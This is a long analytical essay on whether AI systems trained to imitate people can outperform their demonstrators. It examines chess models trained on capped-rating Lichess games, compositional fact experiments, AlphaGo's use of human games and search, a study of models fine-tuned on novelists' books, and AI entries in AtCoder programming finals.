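Both models beat the average demonstrator by more than these figures suggest, since most of the players were below the cap. Whether they beat the best demonstrator depends on how well a rating measures skill. A rating is an estimate from past results, and some people improve faster than their rating does. Among the huge number of players under a cap of 1000, the strongest was probably better than 1000. A few underrated players hardly affect the average, but they set the best-demonstrator baseline. A model 450 points above the cap probably beat them too, but this is less certain for a model 200 points above it.

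The models look much weaker next to people outside the training data. The two successful models outplayed everyone they learned from, but they were about as good as the average player, who is rated around 1500 according to the blog post. The strongest Stockfish level in the test, rated 2142, would score about 98% against a model rated 1450. Strong amateurs play at roughly the level of that Stockfish setting, and champions are far better.

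Zhang and colleagues did not measure the best demonstrator on each position, but the models probably fall well short of that baseline. At low temperature, the model capped at 1000 chose Stockfish's preferred move in only 30% of positions. In many other positions, at least one 1000-rated player would have known the right move, but voting cannot select a good move that most voters miss.

### How blunders pull a rating down

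A rating averages over all of a player's moves, including the worst ones. Suppose one player is steadily at the 1450 level, and another plays the same way except for making a losing blunder on 5% of moves. In a game of 38 moves, the average length of the model's games, the second player has a 14% chance of avoiding such a blunder. If the second player has an even chance in those games and loses the rest, they score 7% against the first. That is a rating gap of about 450 points, even though the stronger player never finds a move that the weaker one doesn't usually play.

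Zhang and colleagues found signs that the models improved in this way. They took 100 games that the model capped at 1000 had played at low temperature against the weakest Stockfish level. For each move, they drew 100 alternatives from the same model at ordinary temperature and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. Low temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to just under 40%. Much of the gain came from large improvements in a few positions, as one would expect if the model were mostly avoiding occasional blunders.

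The same reasoning applies to a single demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a person knows the best answer but sometimes gives a random one, a model that copies this person will outperform them at a low enough temperature. The person could match the model by being more careful.

The researchers therefore do not count their result as evidence that models can find novel solutions. The result shows that a model can outplay its demonstrators, but leaves open whether it can discover anything they could not.

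### From the models' ratings back to people

The models did not play the people they are said to have surpassed. Their ratings come from games against three levels of Stockfish, which were themselves rated through several hundred games against Maia bots. These bots are trained to imitate Lichess players in narrow rating bands, and their ratings are the link to humans. This procedure gave the three Stockfish levels ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142, with stated margins of 45 to 59 points.

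An error anywhere in the chain would shift all three models in the same direction. It would take an error of about 450 points to cancel the result for the model capped at 1000, which seems unlikely, but 200 points would be enough for the model capped at 1300. The third model's failure is the least certain of the three results, because a scale that was only slightly too low could have hidden a success.

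The 300 games also provided less information than their number might suggest. A model rated 1450 should score about 36% against the weakest level, 10% against the middle one and 2% against the strongest. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the 100 games against the weakest level, which on their own leave a margin of error of roughly 70 rating points either way.

More worryingly, the ratings of bots and people may not be quite comparable. The weakest Maia bot learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 but plays at around 1500, an observation that inspired the study. This may be another example of transcendence. But if people try less hard against bots, or if bots are good at exploiting the mistakes of weakened engines, the ratings of both Maia and the new models could be too high. Games against 1000-rated people would settle the question more directly. The rule about illegal moves lowers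 the models' ratings relative to people's, because a model can lose a game by making an illegal move, while Lichess doesn't let people make one.

### Why the third model stopped at 1500

Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' games were not diverse enough. They write that a 1000-rated player is like a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player is not like a noisy 2000-rated one. If 1000-rated players make scattered mistakes, a vote among them can produce play at the 1500 level. Players rated 1500 may make more similar mistakes, which a vote would preserve.

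To test this, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Their measure is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if choices are spread evenly over all legal moves. Diversity was highest in the data capped at 1000 and lowest in the data capped at 1500, as they had predicted. But most positions after about move 16 occur only once, so the measure mainly covers openings and some endgames. It covers little of the middle of the game, where many decisive mistakes happen.

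All three models ended up at about the same strength, so a simpler explanation could be that 1500 was the highest rating a network of this size could reach without being given the board position. Training a larger network on the same games would help to separate the two explanations.

Training on stronger players' games doesn't guarantee a stronger model. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes ten models, each specialised on one grandmaster's games. They scored between 57.8% and 65.6% against Stockfish's lowest level, which a grandmaster would beat almost every time. The lowest-ranked models had the smallest training sets, so a lack of data was probably part of the problem. Grandmasters also calculate many moves ahead, but their game records contain only the moves they chose.

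### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways for an imitator to beat its best demonstrator, which they call skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation. Their simulated experts wrote about an invented world of roughly 25,000 entities linked by 54,500 facts, arranged like those in Wikidata, a public database. The models had to complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is".

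In the fact experiment, denoising, the majority vote from the chess experiment, raised the model's score far above that of its best demonstrator, but not above the score from picking the best demonstrator for each question. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, almost every fact had an expert who knew it, so picking the right expert each time would have scored nearly 100%. A vote can beat that stricter baseline only when people are inconsistent, as when a chess player finds a move one day and misses it the next.

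Selection, which means giving the answer of whoever knows the subject, can at most match the best demonstrator per question. To test it, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 topics and controlled how strictly the experts kept to their own. An expert who knew a share $s$ of a topic wrote down each fact about it with probability

$$p=\alpha s+(1-\alpha).$$

At $\alpha=1$, someone who knows 1% of a topic writes down 1% of the facts, right or wrong. At $\alpha=0.8$, the same person writes down about 21%, nearly all of them wrong. The models became more accurate as $\alpha$ rose towards 1.

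*Mixture of Masters* offers some evidence that selection also helps in chess. Its full system combines five of the single-grandmaster models and learns which to rely on. It played better than otherwise identical systems whose component models had trained on randomly shuffled games, so keeping each player's games together helped. Nobody has separated the effects of selection and voting in the Lichess experiment. Players may know their most-used openings better than other people do, which would give a model some scope for selection.

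Generalisation concerns questions that no demonstrator can answer, such as those that require combining facts from two experts. The average demonstrator, the best demonstrator, the best demonstrator on each question and the pooled demonstrators all score zero on these questions by design, so the model's 34% beats all four baselines. It would not beat two experts who could talk to each other, because each could supply the fact the other lacked.

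The researchers argue that models learn to combine facts when this is simpler than memorising the answers. A model that memorises needs an entry for each two-step answer in its training data, of which there are $|D|$. A model that looks up one fact and then the next needs an entry for each of the $|F|$ single facts, plus a fixed cost $\kappa$ for learning to chain them. Combining is simpler when

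$$|D|\ge |F|+\kappa.$$

With 80,000 two-step examples and 54,500 facts, the experiment meets this condition unless chaining requires the equivalent of 25,500 extra entries. The model still missed two-thirds of the new questions, so a preference for simplicity only partly helps it answer them. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised accuracy to just 37%.

Some later accounts claim more than these experiments showed. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) credits transcendence with combining the strengths of different chess experts into "novel, superior strategies" and cites Abreu and colleagues. But Abreu and colleagues' experiments involved chains of invented facts, not strategies, and the answers followed from what the experts had already written. They say their framework leaves out skill discovery, which would presumably include finding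 a truly new strategy.

### What imitation contributed to AlphaGo

The usual example of an AI finding new strategies is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that trained extensively on human Go games and went on to beat the world's best players. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite it in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AlphaGo's success suggests human data isn't the key limitation. They think a system's design and the amount of computation it can use before it moves matter more.

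*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports separate ratings for some of AlphaGo's parts. One part was a network that learned to predict human moves from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server, between players with amateur ranks of six to nine dan (higher is better). It predicted their moves correctly about 55% of the time.

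On its own, this network had a rating of 1517. It won 55% of its games against Pachi, a program that had reached two dan on KGS, but only 8% against Crazy Stone, which had reached six dan. Those results put it at about three or four dan, so by imitation alone it played below even its weakest demonstrators.

DeepMind then copied the network and improved the copy by reinforcement learning, with more than a million games against earlier versions of itself. The new network won over 80% of its games against the original. An 80% win rate corresponds to a rating gap of about 240 points, which would put the new network at around 1760. Crazy Stone's rating was 1929, so the new network was probably still below six dan when it chose moves without searching ahead.

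The largest gain came from search, which explores many possible continuations and chooses the move that leads to the best results. AlphaGo used the original imitation network to suggest moves during search because it worked better there than the stronger self-taught network. The researchers thought this was because people consider a wider variety of promising moves. Reinforcement learning still contributed indirectly, since a separate value network learned to evaluate positions from 30 million games the self-taught network had played against itself.

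| Version | Added to imitation | Rating | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation network alone | nothing | 1517 | below the weakest demonstrators |
| Imitation network with search | search, scored by the rules of Go | 2416 | probably above the average demonstrator |
| AlphaGo on one machine | search and a value network from self-play | 2890 | about level with a European champion |
| AlphaGo on many machines | the same, with over 20 times the hardware | 3140 | above a European champion |

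The second row is the best support in these results for Yudkowsky and Soares, though they don't mention it. That version used nothing learned from self-play; all its knowledge of good moves came from human games, and its only other guide was the rule that determines who has won. Search alone added about 900 points, and the value network added about 470 more. At the researchers' rate of 230 points per amateur rank, a rating of 2416 corresponds to about eight dan, near the top of the demonstrators' range.

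These conversions are rough. The rating scale rests on one professional's rating, and the programs may have earned their KGS ranks with different versions or time limits. Still, the gap between 1517 and 2416 is too large for these problems to explain. A system that imitates people can play better than imitation alone allows if it also does more computation before each move.

### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and the best player alive

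Fan Hui, the European champion from 2013 to 2015, is the professional who anchors the scale. In October 2015, he played ten games against the version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines. AlphaGo won the five formal games 5–0, with each player given an hour followed by three 30-second periods. It won the five informal games 3–2, with only the 30-second periods. Fan Hui had chosen the time limits, and both sides had agreed in advance that only the formal games would decide the match.

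Fan Hui's two wins against AlphaGo both came in the faster, informal games, but this is weak evidence that he was closer to AlphaGo's level in fast games. If his two wins had fallen at random among the ten games, both would have been informal 22% of the time. The results are better evidence that AlphaGo was stronger overall, since it won eight of the ten games.

Fan Hui's rating of 2908 is higher than the roughly 2620 that would correspond to nine dan on KGS, so by beating him AlphaGo probably surpassed its best demonstrator too. This isn't certain, because Silver, Huang and colleagues describe the KGS players only by rank, and a few strong professionals may have been among them. Fan Hui was far from the best player alive.

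In March 2016, a stronger version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* placed him among the world's top three players at the time, so the match showed that AlphaGo could beat one of the best living experts, but not necessarily the best. A later version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017, and Google DeepMind (2017) reports that it also beat Ke Jie, the world number one. All these versions combined human games with reinforcement learning and search.

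In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move was one that a vote among human players could never have selected. Google estimated the chance of a person playing it at one in 10,000. A pure imitator would almost never play such a move, and at temperature zero it never would. AlphaGo chose it because its search and value network rated it highly. However, Google gave the same odds for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which helped him to his only win, so a move can be extremely rare in human games and still be within the reach of the best human.

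### Does AlphaGo show that human data sets no ceiling?

AlphaGo shows that a system which starts from human games can surpass humans. It doesn't show that imitation alone can do so, because the imitation network was weaker than the people it copied. The question in Yudkowsky and Soares' title is about an AI trained only on human data, which AlphaGo was not. The version with search but no self-play comes closest, and it was rated about 500 points below Fan Hui.

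AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and became stronger than earlier versions of AlphaGo. This shows that Go programs don't need human data, but not how far imitation can go, because AlphaGo Zero never imitated anyone. A side experiment in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, is more informative. They trained a second network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict moves from the KGS games. It predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting from random play. The result is consistent with the researchers' warning that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained to copy it.

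Yudkowsky and Soares also make an argument that doesn't depend on Go. They imagine a model trained to predict what the astronomer Tycho Brahe will write in his journal about the position of Mars. Brahe never worked out the laws of planetary motion, but a model that knew them would predict his entries better, so training would reward it for discovering them. This is a good argument that a model isn't limited in principle to what its demonstrators know. It works because Brahe was recording something he didn't control or fully understand, so his journal contained information from the planets as well as from him. The KGS records have no such outside source, since a person chose every move in them.

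Real models may not make such discoveries. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a note that language models trained on orbital trajectories have failed to apply Newtonian mechanics.

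## Fiction: a model trained on an author's books against writers imitating the author

When a model is trained on one novelist's books, that part of its training has a single demonstrator, who is both the average and the best. This could make fiction a cleaner test of the ceiling claim than chess games by thousands of players. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) came close to running that test. It found that readers preferred a model's imitations of well-known authors to imitations by trained writers, but the authors being imitated did not compete.

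### Authors, imitators and judges

With help from five doctoral students in English literature, the researchers chose 50 award-winning authors, including Ernest Hemingway, Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. To imitate these authors, they paid $75 per passage to 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes, all candidates for an MFA, the usual graduate degree for fiction writers in the United States. For each passage, the writers received 20 excerpts from across the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a scene the author had written. They were asked to write that scene as the author would have, in up to 450 words and with no time limit. Three writers imitated each author, which made 150 human passages.

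The researchers produced machine text in two ways. First, they prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now long outdated, with the same instructions and without training them further. Second, they fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they continued its training on a small, specialised set of examples. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the original excerpts, leaving out the passages they planned to use in the test. Each of the 30 models produced one passage, which readers compared with all three human imitations of the same author.

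The 28 writers also served as expert judges, though never of their own work. The other judges were 516 college-educated readers recruited online. Neither group knew which passages came from a machine. To judge quality, they read two passages and chose the better-written one. To judge style, they also read the author's original and chose the passage that better captured its voice.

### What the readers preferred

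| Machine text | Question | Judges | Judgements | Chose the machine | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Style | Experts | 450 | 29% | 0.16 (0.08–0.29) |
| Prompted | Style | General readers | 2,850 | 51% | 1.06 (0.90–1.25) |
| Prompted | Quality | Experts | 450 | 27% | 0.13 (0.06–0.28) |
| Prompted | Quality | General readers | 2,850 | 57% | 1.82 (1.53–2.15) |
| Fine-tuned | Style | Experts | 270 | 74% | 8.16 (4.69–14.20) |
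| Fine-tuned | Style | General readers | 1,890 | 80% | 16.65 (13.03–21.28) |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | Experts | 270 | 58% | 1.87 (1.16–3.02) |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | General readers | 1,890 | 70% | 5.42 (4.41–6.66) |

The experts clearly preferred the students' passages to those from the prompted models, but they preferred the fine-tuned models' passages to the students'. General readers slightly preferred the prompted models' passages to the students', and fine-tuning strengthened that preference.

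The odds ratios make these preferences look larger than they were. Each comparison enters the analysis twice, once for each passage, so the ratio divides the machine's odds of winning by the human's. If a share $p$ of judgements favours the machine,

$$\text{OR}=\frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2.$$

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that experts chose the model's writing 74% of the time, or 2.9 times as often as the human writer's. The Decoder's *AI models can mimic famous authors' writing styles* instead reported that they chose it eight times more often, and Chakrabarty and colleagues also describe an 8-fold preference.

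### Why the experts changed their verdict

Chakrabarty and colleagues think fine-tuning removed mannerisms that experts dislike. The experts wrote that prompted passages were full of clichés and strained metaphors, and too explicit about their meaning. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In one example based on the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, three experts all preferred a student's passage to prompted GPT-4o's, and three experts all preferred the fine-tuned model's passage to the student's.

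Across the 30 authors, the researchers found no relationship between the amount of training text and readers' preferences. Tulathimutte had published two books, for example, while Haruki Murakami's model learned from 22. The researchers suggest that a consistent style matters more than volume. Another possibility is that much of the gain came from removing GPT-4o's polite default voice, which a small amount of any good fiction might do. The researchers did not test this, for example by fine-tuning a model on one author and asking it to imitate another.

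The experts' 58% preference on quality is also less certain than its interval suggests. The interval allows for differences between readers, but the 270 judgements cover only 90 pairs of passages, and experts tended to agree about each pair. Their lowest reported agreement was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At that level, 270 judgements carry about as much information as 148 independent ones, which gives a margin of about 8 points either way, just enough to reach an even split. The true margin is probably wider because each machine passage appears in three pairs. The 74% preference on style is far enough from 50% that its interval would still exclude an even split after this correction.

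Small differences in editing could matter when the margin is this narrow. The researchers had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned models' passages. They don't mention doing this for the students' passages, one of which misspells "fantasizing" as printed in the paper. They also generated a new passage in the rare cases where a model copied the original or left out part of the summary.

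Using the same people as writers and judges seems less of a problem. If the experts were generally biased against fellow students' work, that bias should also have shown up in the prompted comparison, but there they preferred the human writing.

### Stand-ins for the demonstrators

The authors were the fine-tuned models' demonstrators, but the students wrote the competing passages as stand-ins for them. Readers saw the original passage when they judged style, but they could not choose it. The study therefore does not show a model beating its demonstrators. Literary Hub's *Vauhini Vara and Karan Mahajan* (2026) obscures this by describing students who preferred the imitations "to the writers themselves".

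The result is compatible with the ceiling claim. The fine-tuning stage was imitation, and the researchers sampled from the models at the ordinary temperature. Under these conditions, an exact imitator would tie with its author. If the author writes better than a student imitating the author, a good enough copy should also beat the student. The study reported no win over the authors themselves. Such a win would have needed careful interpretation, because GPT-4o's earlier training went beyond imitation.

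The study gives no figure for how often readers would prefer the original to a student's imitation. That figure matters a lot because, on the scale used for WebGPT, where leads add up, a 58% preference is a lead of 0.31 points over the students and a 70% preference is a lead of 0.84.

| Original preferred to student's imitation | Original preferred to machine, experts | Original preferred to machine, general readers |
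|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 39% |
| 70% | 63% | 50% |
| 80% | 75% | 63% |
| 90% | 87% | 79% |

These estimates are rough because taste in prose does not fit neatly on one scale. Still, experts would prefer the model's versions to the authors' originals only if they preferred the originals to the students' versions less than 58% of the time. That would be a surprisingly small advantage for a group that includes Nobel laureates. General readers are harder to predict because they may not care much for the qualities these authors are admired for.

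The stand-ins also had less to learn from than the fine-tuned models. In the prompting test, people and models worked from the same 20 excerpts, but the fine-tuned model was trained on everything the author had published. Each student imitated more than five authors on average, so few can have been specialists in all of them. A novelist who had spent months studying one author would be a closer match for the fine-tuned model. The reported preferences also average over three students per author, so they do not show how the model compares with the best imitator.

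Chakrabarty and colleagues defend their choice of experts by noting that many prize-winning American authors hold MFAs, and that some of their participants have since won major fellowships or signed with large publishers. Excellent writers without formal training exist, but the researchers found them too hard to sample systematically. These are good reasons to treat the students as skilled writers, but not as substitutes for Kazuo Ishiguro.

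For some authors, it is unclear who the demonstrator is. Han Kang, Yoko Ogawa, Annie Ernaux, Orhan Pamuk and Murakami write their fiction in languages other than English, so the English sentences their models were trained on are largely their translators' work.

### Setting an author against the copy

A direct test would need passages the author wrote but never published. The originals in this study came from published books such as Jonathan Franzen's *Freedom*, so some readers might recognise them. GPT-4o may also have been trained on these books before fine-tuning, so leaving the passages out of the fine-tuning data does not guarantee that they were absent from its training.

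The author and the model would also need the same brief, written by someone else. In the study, every imitator worked from a summary of the author's finished passage, and so was given the author's ideas. In one passage, from Ottessa Moshfegh's *My Year of Rest and Relaxation*, the narrator keeps rewatching footage of a woman, who looks like her lost friend, falling from the World Trade Center. Both the students' and the models' versions include this image, but Moshfegh invented it. The design therefore cannot measure how well a writer chooses what to write about, which is a large part of a novelist's skill.

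The model's and the writers' drafts should get the same editing, or none. The test would also need about 400 independent comparisons to distinguish a 55% preference from an even split, which could mean ten new passages from each of 40 authors. Style is also hard to judge because the author defines the standard. A model could seem more like the author than the author does only by writing passages more typical of the author's work, which is not obviously an achievement.

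No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made this comparison. The closest is an informal contest between the writer Vauhini Vara's own writing and a model's, which she persuaded Chakrabarty to arrange. Her friend Karan Mahajan, a novelist who has known her work for decades, could not tell her writing from the model's, according to Literary Hub. This suggests that the imitation was good, but the contest involved only one author, and Mahajan's failure to tell the texts apart doesn't show which he preferred.

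Larger comparisons have not filled the gap. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite as corroboration a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI text. The quiz supports their broader point that many readers like machine prose, but they do not describe it as a contest between authors and models trained on those authors' books.

### What 450 words can show

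The writer benmauk, in *a simple question about AI and art*, asks why nearly all attempts to prove that AI can write literature use short excerpts and models trained to imitate particular professionals. The question applies to this study. A 450-word passage is less than 1% of a typical book. It can show whether a writer's sentences sound good, but not whether a character changes convincingly over 300 pages or whether an ending gives earlier scenes new meaning.

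The students' small disadvantage in the experts' judgments may partly reflect this. If much of what distinguishes a great novelist shows only over a whole book, a short test with a ready-made plot brings everyone's scores closer together. A tie with the author on such passages would then be weak evidence of the ability to write a novel as good as the author's.

The fine-tuning also did little to teach the models long-range structure. The researchers chose excerpts that made sense without context and treated each as a separate example, so training did not reward connecting one chapter to the next. They did this because models handled very long texts poorly and whole books made inefficient training examples. They also acknowledge that people would have to steer and edit the output to turn it into a publishable book.

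Studies of complete stories test a little more, because a short story has to work as a whole. dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports on one published by Cambridge University Press, and Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) covers another, which suggests people are not very good at telling the two apart. But matching a particular novelist is a much higher standard than writing a story that passes as human-written.

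### What the cheaper text replaces

Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that 100,000 words from their student writers would cost $25,000. Fine-tuning a model on one author cost between $22 and $273, and generating 100,000 words added $3. The median total was $81, a saving of 99.7%. The comparison covers only raw text, not the human work of turning it into a coherent book.

Fine-tuning saves money only if a client wants more than one passage. Its median cost of $78 is slightly more than the $75 a student received for one passage, but further passages from the model cost almost nothing, while each new human passage costs another $75.

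*When AI learns authors voice even experts prefer it*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, argues that these figures make it plausible that AI text will substitute for authors' books. This matters for copyright because American courts consider the effect on the market for the copied work when deciding whether copying is fair use. The argument is strongest for writers who work in a similar style, because the students stood in for them. The comparison with students doesn't show whether readers would choose an AI imitation of Atwood over a new book by Atwood, though a cheap enough imitation might take sales without being as good.

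Readers would also have to be willing to read fiction they know a machine wrote. All the study's judgements were blind, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether the preferences would hold if the machine's authorship were disclosed. They suggest a lower price might win over some readers anyway.

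## Programming contests: the best living competitors under the same clock

The fiction study used students instead of the novelists, but at the AtCoder World Tour Finals the best people at the task compete in person. AtCoder, a Japanese site that runs programming contests, invites twelve leading competitive programmers to each final in Tokyo. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI sponsored the event and entered a system that worked on the same problems for the same hours. One person beat the system in 2025, and no one did in 2026.

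### Two divisions and how they score

The heuristic division sets a single problem for which nobody can realistically find the best possible answer. Contestants write and keep improving programs that find good answers. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) let contestants resubmit without penalty, but at most once every five minutes. After the contest, AtCoder runs each person's last program on new inputs, so tuning a program to the inputs used during the contest doesn't help much.

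In the algorithm division, contestants must find exact solutions to several mathematical problems. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. A contestant gets all of a problem's points or none. Ties go to whoever reached the score sooner, with five minutes added for each wrong submission.

Scores in heuristic contests rise gradually, so we can estimate how much longer a contestant would need to match a given score. This is harder for an algorithm problem, where a contestant can have nothing after six hours and the full solution ten minutes later.

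### Second place in 2025

In the 2025 heuristic final, contestants had ten hours to write a program that moved robots across a grid to their destinations with as few commands as possible. The program could move robots singly or in groups, and could add walls before they set off. The winner, Przemysław Dębiak, simplified the problem, according to a Korean newspaper profile, *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'* (홍, 2026). His program sent the robots along a fixed route as one group, improved the result by rearranging the walls, and moved any stragglers individually at the end. He thought a more elaborate design would take too long to implement.

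GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports that Dębiak scored 1,812,272,558,909 points and OpenAI's model scored 1,654,675,725,406, a lead of about 9.5% for Dębiak. The ranking is easier to interpret than the size of the lead, because the value of a point depends on the problem's scoring formula. A 9.5% lead doesn't necessarily mean that his robots used 9.5% fewer commands.

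The model lost to the best human finalist but beat all the others. Accounts differ on how many others there were. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports eleven other humans in the contest, while heise's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) puts the model ahead of ten. Either way, it did better than the median finalist, and so almost certainly better than nearly every programmer whose code could have been in its training data.

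Dębiak may be one of those programmers. He has competed for about twenty years, and contestants often publish their solutions afterwards, as he did in 2025. OpenAI hasn't said whose code it trained on. If the training data included his earlier programs, the best living expert and the best demonstrator may be the same person. That wasn't possible in the Lichess experiment, because the researchers had removed every strong player's games.

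The winner of a single contest is also a demanding baseline. If the model and twelve humans had all been equally good, the model would have come first only once in thirteen contests on average. So although it came second, it could still be as good as any of the finalists over many contests. Dębiak also cautioned that one contest can't support a firm conclusion.

### First place in both divisions in 2026

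The organisers of the 2026 heuristic final chose a problem intended to favour humans and gave contestants two days. But according to Understanding AI, Dębiak said that OpenAI had "completely demolished human competitors".

The man who had previously beaten the system was not among the finalists. AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026) profiles twelve players, ranked 2 to 13 in its qualifying table, so the top-ranked player was missing too. Eight of the twelve had also qualified in 2025, so the system beat many of the same people again. Its margin was so large that the previous winner's presence probably wouldn't have changed the result.

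The algorithm final is a better test against the best living experts. According to AtCoder's *Algorithm Finalists* (2026), the field included the top four players in the qualifying table, led by Gennady Korotkevich of Belarus, who competes as "tourist". The best human on the day was a different player, "tour1st" from China.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while tour1st scored 4,300. No human solved problem C or E. Given the published point values, tour1st must have solved A, B and D to score 4,300, so the combined solutions of all twelve finalists would have scored no higher.

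That pooled score probably underestimates what the twelve could have done as a team. Each had to divide seven hours among five problems, so someone who spent most of them on D had little time left for C. If they had split up the problems and shared ideas, they might have solved more than three.

Some of the problems were also hard for the system. It had typically finished earlier AtCoder contests in under an hour, and it solved problems A, B and C about as quickly this time. D took about three hours and several failed attempts, and E took longer. Borys Minaiev, a former world champion in university programming who works at OpenAI, said D and E were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. He added that the system could not have solved most of the contest's problems six months earlier.

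### What the same clock left unmatched

The models and the human contestants had the same hours and the same submission limits. The 2025 model ran on its own for all ten hours, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. The 2026 system in the algorithm final had no internet access. heise reports that everyone in the 2025 final used identical hardware supplied by AtCoder. This presumably refers to the machines that ran the finished programs, since a model comparable to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, needs far more hardware than a contestant's computer.

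The five-minute rule limited everyone in the 2025 final to about 120 submissions, but it did not limit how many programs the model could write and discard between them. Dębiak considers the ability to try many changes at once one of AI's strengths. Minaiev described the 2026 system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small program around it that lets it use more computing power during the contest. OpenAI does not seem to have published how much computing power it used in either year.

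Fatigue also put the human contestants at a disadvantage. Dębiak had slept about ten hours in the three days around the 2025 final, and might have won by more if he had been rested. In 2026, AtCoder accepted no submissions between 22:00 and 08:00, which gave contestants a chance to sleep. If OpenAI's system kept working through the night, it gained up to ten extra hours of work.

A client who only wants a good result can ignore these differences, as with WebGPT's 64 attempts. But to learn whether the system can find solutions that people can't, we would need to know what people could solve with more time.

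### Faster than the best or beyond them

Let $h(t)$ be an expert's score after $t$ hours, and $m(T)$ the system's final score in a contest lasting $T$ hours. The time the expert needs to match the system is

$$t^*=\min\{t:\ h(t)\ge m(T)\}.$$

If the expert could match the system's score in some finite time $t^*$ longer than the contest, the system is faster than the expert. If no amount of time would be enough, the system has reached a score the expert cannot. A contest ends at time $T$, so a win for the system shows only that the expert's score was lower at that point, $h(T)<m(T)$, which is true in both cases.

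In 2025, Dębiak matched the model's final score within the ten hours. But the model led for most of the contest, so it might well have won a five-hour version. It produced a good program faster than Dębiak, who was better at improving one over ten hours.

For 2026, Dębiak told Understanding AI that humans would probably need at least a few more days to match the system's heuristic score. If "a few" means three, they would need five days instead of two, or two and a half times as long. He stressed that the number is hard to predict, and "at least" means it could be much higher. Still, his guess suggests that the system is faster than the best people but that they could match it given more time, which the points alone could not show.

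| Human baseline | 2025 heuristic | 2026 heuristic | 2026 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median finalist | above | above | above |
| Best finalist | below | above | above |
| All finalists pooled | below | unknown | above |
| Best players with a few more days | below | level or above, by Dębiak's guess | unknown |

For the heuristic finals, the pooled row uses whichever finalist's program does best on each test input. The 2025 model lost to Dębiak, so it would also have lost to a pool that included him.

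All twelve experts failed to solve problems C and E of the algorithm final in seven hours, but this may not show that the system was beyond the experts. AtCoder needs a correct solution to judge submissions, so someone presumably knew how to solve both problems before the contest began. We can't infer from this how long a contestant would have needed, because a problem's writer can start from a neat idea and build the problem around it, much like the writer of Yudkowsky's list of primes. A larger pool of contestants might also have solved them in time. AtCoder put the same problems in an open contest with the same seven-hour limit.

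### Winning one contest for $1,300

In December 2025, between the two finals, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won a regular four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 human participants. The task was to plan production with machines that make apples and machines that make other machines. The agent used two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, to write many programs in parallel, kept the best and used the results to guide the next round. It made 4,773 model calls, about one every three seconds, and cost about $1,300. At $100 an hour, that would pay for 13 hours of a programmer's time, over three times the length of the contest.

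Sakana describes the winning program as a novel algorithm that outperformed the solution the problem setters had intended. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees these contests at AtCoder, agreed that it went beyond the setters' expectations, but noted that the human runner-up, yosupo, had also escaped dead ends by changing large parts of the plan at once. The agent carried out that idea better, though yosupo had found it within the same four hours.

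Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models because a good solution seemed to need insight from experiments. He found no sign of that insight in the agent's logs and thought humans were still better at that part. He attributed the agent's advantage to doing more trial and error than any human could.

One win is also weak evidence of average performance. Sakana calculated a rating of 2592 for the agent from its results across contests, which would place it 66th among active users. The lowest-rated of the twelve heuristic finalists in 2026 had a rating of 2904. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that an earlier version came 21st among more than 1,000 people in May 2025. So dozens of people had done better than the agent over many contests, even though it beat every human competitor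 that day in December.

### Students as the best humans

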